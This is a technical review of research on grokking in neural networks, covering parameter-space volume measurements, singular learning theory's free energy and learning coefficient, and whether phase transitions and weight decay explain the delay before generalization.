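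Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, tried the method on a very small problem, in which a network learned from 40 points to tell which of two intertwined spirals a point belonged to. At several levels of training loss, Zhang compared the volume-weighted average test accuracy of all networks with that loss to the test accuracy of 100 networks trained by Adam. The volume averages lay between 83 and 87 percent and the trained networks scored between 71 and 78 percent, so a typical network generalized better than a trained one at the same training loss.

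### The volume map of modular arithmetic

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) made this measurement on networks that grok. They used Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer on three tasks modulo 67, with half of the 4,489 input pairs as training data.

Their sampler replaces the random changes of step 1 with simulated motion, in which each parameter moves like a particle with a position and a velocity. The slope of the penalty pushes the particle, while friction and random kicks hold its average energy steady. The method can handle hundreds of thousands of parameters because it uses gradients. Test accuracy changes in jumps and has no gradient, so they replaced it with a smoothed version. The map for addition took 60 million updates and about 6,000 hours of GPU time. The sampler can measure volume but can't be used for training, because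 it uses the held-out answers at every step.

| Task (modulo 67) | Training with AdamW | Highest-volume states at low training loss |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | Generalizes after a delay | Generalize |
| x² + y | Generalizes after a longer delay | Generalize far better than the trained network at the same loss |
| x³ + xy² + y | Never generalizes | Do not generalize |

On the first two tasks, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) took a roughly L-shaped path across the map. Training loss fell while test accuracy stayed low, and then accuracy rose with the loss already low. During the plateau in test accuracy, the network was therefore far from the states with the most volume.

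The third task is a useful control because if the sampler favoured high test accuracy for some technical reason, it should have done so here too. Some states reached about 20 percent accuracy, compared with 1.5 percent for guessing, but they did not have the most volume.

For addition, the result means that one rule and its close approximations fill more of parameter space than all of the roughly 10^4,100 memorizing functions that fit this training set. This is possible because volumes multiply across parameters. The network has roughly 200,000 parameters, so if the rule has 5 percent more room in each one than a memorizing function does, its volume is 1.05^200,000, or about 10^4,200, times as large.

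Zhang and colleagues also looked for an entropy barrier between the memorizing and generalizing states, which would be a band of intermediate test accuracies with so little volume that a network would rarely pass through it. They found none, so they reject an earlier theory that grokking is a first-order phase transition, in which a network has to cross such a barrier. The lack of a barrier also fits the narrow spread of grokking times across seeds.

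They compare grokking to glass formation. A liquid that cools too quickly has no time to form a crystal, so it freezes into a disordered state and then relaxes very slowly. On this analogy, the optimizer lowers the training loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorizing state. The gradients there are weak, so the network takes a long time to drift to the larger generalizing region.

If the map is right, the memorizing state is the one that departs from the posterior and the final state is closer to it, which the plateau alone cannot establish. The "arrival of the frequent" would then fail on these tasks, because training first finds a solution that occupies much less parameter space than the final one.

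### Two attempts to remove the delay

As a check, Zhang and colleagues removed grokking and measured the volumes again. They rescaled the weights after every step to keep their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, at 30. Networks of three widths learned addition with almost no delay. During training, they stayed close to the highest-volume states, though their test accuracy was slightly lower.

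The glass analogy predicts this, since a liquid that cools slowly stays near equilibrium. But fixing the norm also changes the parameter space being sampled. At norm 30 the sampler could no longer reach strongly memorizing states, so training may have missed them simply because there were hardly any.

In the second check, Zhang and colleagues did not constrain the weight norm. They built an optimizer called WanD, which works like their sampler but uses only the training loss. It pushes the network away from loss levels the network has already visited and adds random noise. On modular addition, training and test accuracy rose almost together, while the weight norm kept growing and reached about 175, nearly six times the value in the first check. Generalization therefore requires neither a small norm nor weight decay.

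WanD and AdamW both took about 2,000 steps to generalize, so WanD closed the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing only by fitting the data later. On x² + y, a mixture of the two generalized nearly three times as fast as AdamW alone, but its proportions depended on test accuracy, so the held-out answers had some influence on training. WanD, which Zhang and colleagues call a toy optimizer, is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable close to generalization.

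Still, WanD provides evidence for the volume claim without relying on the map. A noisy search with no preference for small weights and no access to held-out data reached a generalizing solution, as expected if such solutions fill most of the low-loss volume.

### What the map cannot settle

Parameter space is infinite, so to get finite volumes, Zhang and colleagues confined each layer's weights to a box that covers the values training usually reaches. The Bayesian theory uses the distribution of the initial weights instead. If that is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, it raises the odds of a solution with norm 30 over one with norm 40 by a factor of e^35,000, or about 10^15,200, compared with a uniform distribution. This factor is far larger than the 4,100 orders of magnitude by which the memorizing functions outnumber addition. Using the initial distribution could therefore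 strengthen the result or reverse it, depending on the norms at which each kind of solution has most of its mass.

The check at norm 30 partly avoids this problem. If all the initial weights have the same spread, the bell curve gives every point on the sphere the same density, so volume is proportional to prior mass there. That supports the claim for norm 30, but not for the larger norms at which networks memorize.

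A second gap is that low loss is a stricter condition than exact fit. A network that gets every training answer right can still have a loss near ln 67, about 4.2, if it scores each right answer barely above the other 66. Volume generally grows with the allowed loss, so most networks that fit exactly may be barely correct in this way. The map shows that generalizing solutions dominate at much lower losses, so its result applies to a stricter posterior, one that requires low loss as well as correct answers.

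The lack of a barrier is also less certain than it looks, because the map reduces hundreds of thousands of dimensions to two. Networks with 50 percent test accuracy could form two separate groups, one next to the memorizing solutions and one next to the generalizing ones. The map would add their volumes together and show no dip, even if no low-loss path joined them. The sampler can travel between the groups through regions of higher loss, so its success does not prove that such a path exists. Zhang and colleagues also found no barrier when they used test loss instead of test accuracy, but that map has only two dimensions as well. Better evidence comes from training runs, in which Nanda and colleagues saw the circuit grow steadily during the plateau.

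They list the study's scope as a limitation because they tested only one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) accepts the volume result but objects that it "does not characterize the dynamics directly", since volumes do not show how fast a network moves through parameter space.

### Volume is one of two factors

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose write down an identity that separates these two things. Let A and B be two regions with low training loss, such as the generalizing and the memorizing solutions. Then

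log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ(A)/μ(B)] + log [ρ(A)/ρ(B)]

Here P is the probability that training has put the network in a region by a given time, and μ is the region's prior mass. The last term compares average densities, where the density ρ is how much more often training produces a point in the region than the initial random draw would. The strong volume hypothesis is in effect the claim that this last term is zero once the losses are equal.

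In the two-state model, the odds start at 99 to 1 for memorizing even though the generalizing region has 1,000 times more volume, so the density factor must favour the memorizing region by 99,000 to 1. If the map of modular arithmetic is right, the real factor during the plateau is vastly larger. Grokking is compatible with a restricted hypothesis that Scherlis and Belrose suggest, in which the volume term has to outweigh the density term only at the end of training.

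Even by the end, training doesn't always reach the kind of solution that fills the most parameter space. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) discusses a well-studied exception, the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Nearly all of its solutions are isolated from one another, and training algorithms hardly ever find these isolated solutions. The algorithms instead find rare, dense clusters of solutions, which generalize better.

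### On images, training usually beats the typical network

Researchers have disputed the volume hypothesis for longer on image tasks. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used rejection sampling on small training sets and found that the accepted networks did about as well on test data as networks trained by SGD. They concluded that generalization comes mainly from the shape of the loss landscape and doesn't require a special implicit bias in SGD.

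Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and random sampling to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for these networks. This makes the outputs large, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the answers are right, and SGD nearly stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small image networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training images. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy and random sampling 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3 percent. Random sampling's accuracy stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer in these networks does not change which answer scores highest.

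Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fit the data, and nearly all of them improved. They conclude that functions that generalize well occupy a small part of the parameter volume that fits the data, at least with so few images. Large starting weights are also known to lengthen the delay in grokking. In both cases the network fits its data, the gradients shrink, and test accuracy stays lower than it would be if the weights moved further.

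So typical networks did worse than trained ones here, whereas in modular arithmetic they did better than networks on the plateau. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same molecular-dynamics method on several other kinds of task and found that high-volume states generally matched or beat trained networks, although the advantage was smaller in wide networks.

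Pakman and colleagues proposed that training-set size explains the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues used many more. They ran Wang-Landau experiments at three training-set sizes, using networks with weights of +1 or −1. The table shows SGD's lead in test accuracy, in percentage points, over the typical network that fits the training data.

| Dataset | Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
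|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | Wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's lead shrinks considerably from 30 to 300 images in every row. From 300 to 600, it shrinks in three rows and grows slightly in the other three. SGD stays ahead throughout, so the experiment does not reproduce Yang and colleagues' finding that typical networks overtake trained ones. Restricting weights to two values may inflate SGD's lead, given how the binary perceptron behaves.

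Pakman and colleagues also found that the volume became more sharply concentrated around one level of test accuracy as the data grew. With more data, it therefore matters less which fitting network you draw, provided it is a typical one.

The amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the two sides also use different standards for fitting. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, accept any network with perfect training accuracy, while the studies that favour volume compare networks at a very low training loss. Low loss usually means that the network scores the right answer well above the others, and this wide margin tends to help on new data. But Peleg and Hein found that after one pass through the data, SGD's networks had margins similar to those of the random networks and still generalized better at equal margin. The different standards therefore probably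 account for only some of the disagreement.

There is also no simple rule for which architectures give generalizing solutions more volume. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that randomly sampled solutions in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, generalize worse as width increases and better as depth increases. The spiral networks followed the same pattern, but Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt and width made little difference, and Pakman and colleagues found that width usually helped. An answer for one-layer transformers on modular addition may therefore not carry over to other networks.

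### The room around a single network

Measuring the volume around one trained network takes much less computation than mapping the whole parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, move away in many random directions, and record how far they can go before the network's outputs change by more than a small amount. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the network behaves nearly the same way, weighting it by the distribution of the initial weights. This distribution is the prior that the Bayesian theory calls for.

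The volumes are extremely small. A random draw has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the neighbourhood of Pythia 31M, a small language model. This estimate tends to be too low, because a few very long directions can contain most of the volume and random directions usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flat directions more often, but they do not know how accurate the estimates are.

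One experiment compared good and bad generalization in two image networks with 3.4 million parameters each. The first was trained normally. The second was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images, a technique called poisoning, which produces a network that fits its training data but generalizes poorly. The poisoned network ended with the smaller neighbourhood, but it had the larger one for much of training. The order reversed only at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit strongly. Before then, poisoning had mainly slowed its learning, and neighbourhoods usually shrink as a network learns more.

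This agrees with the map of modular arithmetic, since each overfitted solution has a smaller neighbourhood. But it does not show whether generalizing or memorizing solutions fill more volume in total, because memorizing neighbourhoods may be far more numerous. The size of a neighbourhood also depends on the data, and adding data changes which solutions have large ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) finds that the solutions from training on a small dataset have the largest volume when only that dataset defines the loss.

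### Complexity rises and falls

A network in a larger region of parameter space is also easier to describe. Specifying a region that takes up one part in 2^n of the space takes n bits, so each halving of the volume adds one bit. If grokking moves a network from a smaller region to a larger one, its description should get shorter.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tested this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) by compressing networks throughout training. Ordinary file compression shows almost nothing, because most of the information in the weights is random noise left over from the start of training. So they first rounded each network's weights and replaced its weight matrices with simpler approximations, going as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set tolerance. They then compressed the result, and the files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with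 direct compression.

In transformers trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, file size rose while the networks memorized, peaked, and fell as they generalized. The pattern held at several tolerances. This is the first measurement here that follows the same networks through the whole transition, and it supports the same answer as the volume map.

Part of the fall may come from the training method. The networks in the main experiment were trained with weight decay, noise added to the weights, and a penalty on the number of independent directions their weight matrices use. The penalty and the noise both push a network toward weights that compress well. A cruder version of the measurement, which only rounds the weights, did not detect the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay alone on addition and subtraction. File size is also just an upper limit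 on complexity, so part of the fall may occur because the compressor handles the later weights better.

Networks trained without any of these pressures stayed at high complexity and did not generalize during the experiment. So even if generalizing solutions fill more of parameter space, training without such pressures can fail to reach them in the time observed.

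## Can free energy explain the delay?

Researchers have measured volumes in only a few small networks, so a theory that predicts which solutions the posterior favours would be useful. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for neural networks and similar models, gives a formula for the posterior mass around a solution. Several papers use it to describe grokking as a move from a region with less posterior mass to one with more. The formula can explain why the move goes in that direction, but it doesn't include the number of training steps, so it can't predict how long the plateau lasts.

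### The free energy of a basin

Let n be the number of training examples and L(θ) the average loss per example. The posterior density at θ is proportional to ρ(θ) exp(−nL(θ)), where ρ is again the density of the initial random draw. Integrating this product over a basin gives the basin's unnormalized posterior mass, Z. Its free energy is F = −ln Z, so lower free energy means more posterior mass. If one basin's free energy is 10 lower than another's, it has e^10, or about 22,000, times as much posterior mass.

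Z depends on how much of the basin lies close to its lowest point. Let L* be the lowest loss in the basin, and let V(ε) be the prior mass of the parameters whose loss is within ε of L*. For small ε, this mass follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss depends on a single weight w as w², it stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so V shrinks like ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. Each additional weight of this kind adds 1/2 to λ. A weight that affects the loss only as w⁴ adds 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A textbook statistical model with d parameters therefore has λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower coefficient, because many changes to their weights leave the function unchanged.

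The factor exp(−nL) barely distinguishes between parameters whose losses are within about 1/n of each other, but it strongly suppresses parameters with higher losses. Z is therefore roughly exp(−nL*) × V(1/n), which equals c × exp(−nL*) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL* + λ ln n − ln c

Doing the integral properly changes only the constant, except that some basins have an extra term of order ln ln n. The first term penalizes a poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. The constant contains c, which reflects how large the basin is at a fixed tolerance. The volume map of modular arithmetic compared the sizes of regions at given losses, whereas λ describes how fast a region shrinks as the loss falls. Because basins can shrink at different rates, one can be larger than another at a loss of 0.1 but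 smaller at 0.001.

### Switches that depend on the amount of data

Suppose a simple basin has a coefficient of 20 and a complex one has a coefficient of 50, and the lowest loss in the simple basin is 0.001 higher. Ignoring constants, the worse fit adds 0.001n to the simple basin's free energy, and the greater complexity adds 30 ln n to the complex basin's.

| Examples (n) | Extra cost of the simple basin | Extra cost of the complex basin | The posterior favours |
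|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 207 | Simple, by e^206 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 345 | Simple, by e^245 |
| 386,000 | 386 | 386 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 414 | Complex, by e^586 |

The posterior switches from the simple basin to the complex one near n = 386,000. The constants can shift this point. If the simple basin were also e^100 times larger at a fixed tolerance, the switch would come at about 493,000 examples.

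This switch happens as the dataset grows, whereas grokking happens on a fixed dataset as training continues. In the run by Power and colleagues, n stayed at 4,656, so each basin had the same free energy at step 1,000 as at step 1,000,000. The switch also goes in the opposite direction, since more data moves the posterior toward more complex solutions, while a network that groks appears to become simpler.

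*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of switch in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. It represents inputs as directions in a plane, and in the important solutions these directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth. A hexagon represents all six, which lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 but raises the coefficient from 7 to 8.5.

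The formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon near 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the actual posterior, using ten datasets of each size, the switch came between 600 and 700. So the formula can be accurate even with a moderate number of examples, at least in a network this small.

They then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. Across 400 runs that started from posterior samples for a much smaller dataset, the loss repeatedly settled on plateaus that matched the known polygons, but they never saw a network go from a pentagon to a hexagon. They conclude there is "no necessary relation" between the two kinds of transition, because the regions may be far apart or a high barrier may separate them. Jesse Hoogland, who directs a group that works on applications of the theory, says in Filan's interview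 *38.2* that much of the research is still about how far the theory's Bayesian predictions carry over to SGD.

Chen and colleagues propose a looser connection, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They expect that whenever training switches a network from one kind of solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some dataset size. Every switch they observed during training lowered the loss and raised the estimated coefficient, as Bayesian switches generally do.

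Grokking fits this pattern poorly. The network already fits its training data, so moving to the generalizing solution lowers the training loss only slightly. If the coefficient also falls, the generalizing basin has the lower free energy at every large n, and only the constants could make memorizing more probable under the posterior on a smaller dataset. On this account, a network on the plateau is in a region that already has less posterior probability than the generalizing basin, and free energy doesn't explain why it stays there.

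### A coefficient that peaks and then falls

The account requires the coefficient to fall during grokking. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input, on 40 percent of the sums modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell while training accuracy stayed the same and held-out accuracy rose sharply. The estimate uses only training data, so the held-out answers cannot have influenced it.

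The rise and fall resembles what DeMoss and colleagues found when they compressed networks during training. This pattern supports the idea that the later solution is simpler, but Cullen and colleagues don't claim that it explains the timing. In their account, the coefficient ranks basins that fit the data about equally well, and "the training-time transition between them is governed by optimisation dynamics". They also say that they don't treat training time as a stand-in for sample size.

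The estimate is sensitive to sampler settings. The sampler starts at the trained weights and moves randomly around them, while a spring-like penalty pulls it back. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by a constant. When Cullen and colleagues applied this method to a single trained network with different sampler settings, the results varied by orders of magnitude.

The reason is easiest to see in a valley where the loss rises as (h/2)w² along some direction. With their standard settings, a long run of the sampler would count that direction as

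½ × 30h / (30h + 5)

A direction much steeper than h = 1/6 adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate, as the theory requires, and a much flatter one adds almost nothing. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions steeper than a cutoff that the experimenter chooses. It could fall because the landscape becomes flatter at that scale, even if the exact coefficient stays the same.

They also tracked the total curvature of the loss, which peaked and fell together with the coefficient during grokking. After the networks had generalized, the curvature started to rise again while the coefficient kept falling, which suggests that more than a general flattening is going on. You would expect this if the network came to depend on fewer directions, each steeper.

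### The formulas give the opposite order

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the coefficient, which could in principle show, without any sampling, that generalizing basins are simpler. The formulas give the following values for the network in the experiment, where p is the modulus and K is the number of hidden units.

| Solution | Weights allowed to vary | Formula | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
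|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, with the first layer frozen | 54,272 | At most pK/2 | At most 27,136 |
| Late, with features learned | 162,816 | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The late solution comes out about three times as complex as the memorizing one, but the paper argues that the late solution is simpler.

Part of the problem is that the two values belong to different parameter spaces. The memorizing formula describes a network that can change only its output layer, since memorizing networks barely change their features early in training. But the real network's posterior covers all of its weights, and a coefficient for one space doesn't measure posterior mass in another. Letting the first layer vary can only add directions that affect the loss, so it raises the memorizing value. The formula for the late solution could even apply to a memorizing network, because its conditions depend on how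 the hidden units relate to each other, not on held-out answers. Both solutions would then have the same value, 80,896, which would remove the contradiction but favor neither solution.

The late value is also too high for this task. In these formulas, the coefficient is half the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the outputs, and that number cannot exceed the number of outputs. The full table has 2,809 sums with 53 output scores each, or 148,877 outputs, so the coefficient can be at most about 74,400. For the 1,123 training sums, the limit is about 29,800. The formula's value exceeds both limits because the formula assumes that any change in the function the network computes affects the loss, including changes that appear only on inputs that aren't pairs of numbers.

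If a memorizing network's coefficient reaches the upper limit of 27,136 with the first layer frozen, it must be between 27,136 and about 29,800 when all the weights can vary. In that case, the stated order holds only if the trained late solution's coefficient is well below its generic value.

Cullen and colleagues note that a solution may use fewer distinct hidden units than the network has. The number it uses, called the effective width, then replaces K in the formula. Each distinct unit contributes 79, so the late solution would be simpler than the memorizing one if it used at most 343 of the 1,024 units. Researchers have found structured circuits in networks trained on modular addition, which makes some reduction in effective width plausible.

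Their own experiments limit this argument. The final estimated coefficient grew in proportion to K, which they take as evidence that a wide network is not just a narrow solution with spare units. A generalizing circuit of fixed size would not produce such growth, but one that always used, say, a quarter of the available units would, and it would also restore the order. Finding out whether trained networks do this would require counting their distinct units. Until then, the case for a simpler late solution depends on the measured fall in the coefficient, not on the formulas.

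### Memorizing costs more as the data grow

*Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), an earlier hackathon project, compared the two kinds of solution more directly. It estimated the coefficient for networks fully trained on either addition modulo p or a table of random answers, which a network can only memorize. For addition, the coefficient grew linearly, at about 8p. For the random tables, it grew quadratically, and up to p = 25 it was almost exactly the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset.

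At p = 23, this gives about 184 for the generalizing network and 423 for the memorizing one. The close match to the number of examples is probably partly luck. The random tables gave the same answer for a and b in either order, so a table with p = 25 contains at most 325 separate answers, fewer than the 500 training examples. Still, the difference between linear and quadratic growth doesn't depend on that match.

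The local coefficient describes one basin at a time, so it doesn't show whether the generalizing basin outweighs the far more numerous memorizing basins together. These figures allow a rough estimate. With 423 training examples at p = 23, the generalizing basin's free energy would be lower than a memorizing basin's by about (423 − 184) × ln 423, or 1,445, which is a factor of about 10^628 in posterior mass. The remaining 106 sums have about 10^144 possible sets of answers. Even if each set had its own memorizing basin, the generalizing basin would still outweigh them combined. This calculation ignores the constants and the different ways in which weights can compute the same function, and it applies a large-n formula to a few hundred examples. But it agrees with the volume map, which Zhang and colleagues obtained by a completely different method.

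Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the coefficient rose only slightly when they made the network more than three times as large, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to width. At p = 53, Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimate is about 424, while Cullen and colleagues' formula gives 80,896. The networks and sampler settings differ, so at most one can compare the trends within each study.

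Panickssery and Vaintrob also tracked the coefficient during training and reported that it followed the held-out loss. A reader objected that the curve doesn't clearly show when the network starts to generalize, and that the rise in the coefficient might only reflect the falling training loss. This objection is weaker against the later result, in which the coefficient falls after training accuracy has levelled off.

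The standard free energy formula follows a fixed solution as data accumulate, but a memorizing solution has to change with every new example. If each example adds about one unit to the memorizing solution's coefficient while the generalizing solution's coefficient stays at 8p, the two are equal at 8p examples. For p = 53 this is 424 examples, or 15 percent of the table. The posterior would favour memorizing below that point and generalizing above it. This would help explain why networks need a minimum amount of data to generalize, but not how long they take to do so.

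### Can the drop in free energy predict the delay?

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to predict the delay from free energy. The idea comes from chemistry, where a reaction's rate depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada proposed that the number of steps between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two states.

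To test this, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40 percent of the sums modulo 53 and analyzed only the 168 that grokked. Plotting the logarithm of the delay against the change in free energy gave a downward slope but a low R², so the change in free energy accounted for little of the variation. Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis, but defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive when free energy falls, and then describes it as negative. This makes it unclear whether larger drops went with longer or shorter delays.

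A second test used 60 copies of the kind of network that Chen and colleagues studied. Lakkapragada found that the slope changed sign under a different method for detecting transitions, and calls the result inconclusive.

Even a clean result would have been hard to interpret, because the size of a drop in free energy doesn't determine how quickly it happens. The rate of a chemical reaction depends on the barrier between two states, and Kozyrev's escape rate similarly depends on the free energy of the passage out of a region. A network could therefore take a long time to reach a state with much lower free energy, or quickly reach one where it is only slightly lower. Lakkapragada leaves measuring the barrier to future work.

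### A transition inside each neuron

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, do derive a barrier, using a different theory. They study networks trained with weight decay by Langevin dynamics (noisy gradient descent) until the weights reach their stationary distribution. This distribution is the Bayesian posterior under a Gaussian prior, so training samples from the posterior by construction.

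In one of Rubin and colleagues' two models, the network learns a target function that depends on its input only along a single direction. For each neuron, they track a number Φ that measures how closely its weights align with that direction. When the number of inputs d is large, the probability of Φ is proportional to exp(−d × S(Φ)), where S is a smooth curve, so nearly every neuron has a Φ at one of the lowest points of S.

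At first the only lowest point is at Φ = 0, where neurons have not learned the direction. The position of the transition depends on a single quantity:

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of examples, N the number of neurons, σ² the strength of the noise and σ_a² the spread of the output weights under the prior. In the worked example, when u reaches about 30.2, the free energy at two points near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 becomes as low as it is at Φ = 0. The transition is first-order because these points are already far from zero and separated from it by a barrier. Doubling the data quadruples u, so a network with four times as many neurons needs twice as much data to reach the transition. The theory does not include the number of training steps, because it describes only the state after training has settled.

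Rubin and colleagues compare how the network's neurons then align with the target to steam condensing into water. Compressing steam forms droplets, which relieve the pressure, so steam and water coexist for a while. Similarly, once some neurons have aligned with the target, the remaining error is smaller, and aligning more neurons reduces it less. The network passes through a mixed phase, in which some neurons have learned the feature and others haven't. With enough data, all of them learn it. Their second model, which learns modular addition, has the same phases.

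Rubin and colleagues can both be right about this barrier and consistent with Zhang and colleagues, who found no barrier between memorizing and generalizing states. Zhang and colleagues map the test accuracy of a whole network, while Rubin and colleagues find the barrier in the weights of a single neuron. Suppose that each of 512 neurons is almost always either fully aligned or not aligned at all. Networks with half their neurons aligned are still very common, because there are about 10^153 ways to choose which half. As neurons switch one after another, the network can pass through every intermediate accuracy without entering a region of low volume.

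Many neurons switching separately would also be consistent with the narrow spread of grokking times across seeds. But in the runs without batch noise, there is no noise to carry neurons over a barrier, so either there is no barrier or the gradient removes it during training.

The two results also concern different situations. Rubin and colleagues replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which they acknowledge "washes out" the difference between training and test performance, so their equations have no memorizing solution. The equations describe how a feature appears in a network that has not yet learned it, whereas a network on the plateau already fits its data in another way. An appendix shows that the same changes in the neurons occur with finite datasets, where the gap between training and test performance appears. The theory supports a sharp threshold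 in the amount of data, but it explains a delay only if something else keeps the network from settling into equilibrium.

### Looking for the transition in real networks

True phase transitions exist only in the limit of infinitely large systems, so physicists test for them by comparing systems of increasing size. A sharp change in one network is therefore not enough to establish one. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to modular addition. They treated the modulus p as the system size and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. They trained transformers of a fixed design, with 50 seeds for each combination of modulus and training share.

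They measured structure from the network's internal activity on held-out inputs. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the variation in the five strongest directions and the variation in all the others, so it is high when a few patterns dominate. For each p, they calculated how the distribution of this measure across seeds changed with the training share. In a true transition, the curves for different values of p should cross at a common point. The curves crossed at about 39 percent of the table in a first set of experiments and at about 42 percent in a denser follow-up with p up to 397.

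At a transition, the variation between seeds should also keep growing with size, whereas at a gradual change it should level off. Unlimited growth fitted much better than levelling off, by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. That is strong evidence against the specific levelling-off curve tested, but the follow-up included only six sizes, and a curve that levels off later could still fit.

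Whether the transition is first-order remains open. At the largest sizes, one statistic became strongly negative, as it would at a first-order transition. But networks trained from different seeds did not split into a structured group and an unstructured one. The lack of a split doesn't count against Rubin and colleagues, because in their mixed phase each network contains both structured and unstructured neurons, so all the networks can look alike.

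The position of the boundary is harder to reconcile with free energy. If memorizing adds about one unit of free energy per training example and the rule adds 8p units in total, the posterior should switch from memorizing to the rule when the training share reaches 8/p, which falls from about 5 percent at p = 149 to 2 percent at p = 397. Bi and colleagues found no significant drift across this range, and their boundary is many times higher than predicted. The 8p figure may not apply, because it comes from a different kind of network. The boundary may also have little to do with the posterior. They trained each network for 40,000 steps, and the delay grows rapidly as data are removed, so the boundary may partly mark where the delay exceeds the run.

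*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (Opus and Lu, 2026) reports a similar dependence on data. Opus and Lu trained networks on different shares of the sums modulo 113, with 16 seeds per share and a limit of 40,000 epochs. None of the networks grokked on 25 percent of the sums, 11 did on 30 percent, and all 16 did on 40 percent. Each share used a different random split, which could account for some of the difference.

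Opus and Lu mainly wanted to find out whether separately trained networks become more alike in their weights when they grok, or divide into distinct families. Comparing the weights requires matching up the hidden units first, because networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. The matching procedure reordered the weights but not the bias terms, which changed the functions the networks computed. Opus and Lu therefore recorded the outcome as undetermined, and it is not evidence for or against a transition.

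Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, looked for a transition in the posterior without training. The method moves a population of 1,000 networks through steadily lower levels of loss, records how much prior mass remains at each level, and uses this to reconstruct the posterior distribution over loss. Two peaks in this distribution would indicate a transition.

Yallup first tested the method on an artificial problem with a wide region and a narrow one, where the narrow region holds 90 percent of the posterior mass. The new method found both regions, but a standard sampler that gradually increases the influence of the data stayed in the wide one. So even a procedure designed to sample the posterior can miss most of its mass when there is a first-order transition.

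Yallup found only one peak and no evidence of a transition in neural networks with 528 to 1,280 parameters, trained on five standard classification datasets. The method would blur very small features, but not a large barrier. The result shows that neural networks don't generally have such transitions, but it doesn't settle whether they occur in modular addition, because none of the five datasets is a standard grokking task. Applying the same method to a network that groks could show whether the posterior has separate memorizing and generalizing peaks at a fixed amount of data. None of the experiments on trained networks can show this.

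## Is weight decay the prior at work?

In the model that Rubin and colleagues studied, weight decay supplies the prior, and added noise makes training sample from the posterior. Most grokking experiments also use weight decay, but with much less noise or none. Weight decay still corresponds to a prior, but training moves toward the posterior's peak instead of sampling from it. The peak and a typical sample can give very different predictions on held-out data, and in the simplest models this difference fully explains grokking.

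### A penalty that equals a prior

Weight decay usually enters training as an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the weights. With average loss L(θ) and decay strength γ, training minimizes

L(θ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights. A gradient step on the penalty alone, with learning rate η, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ.

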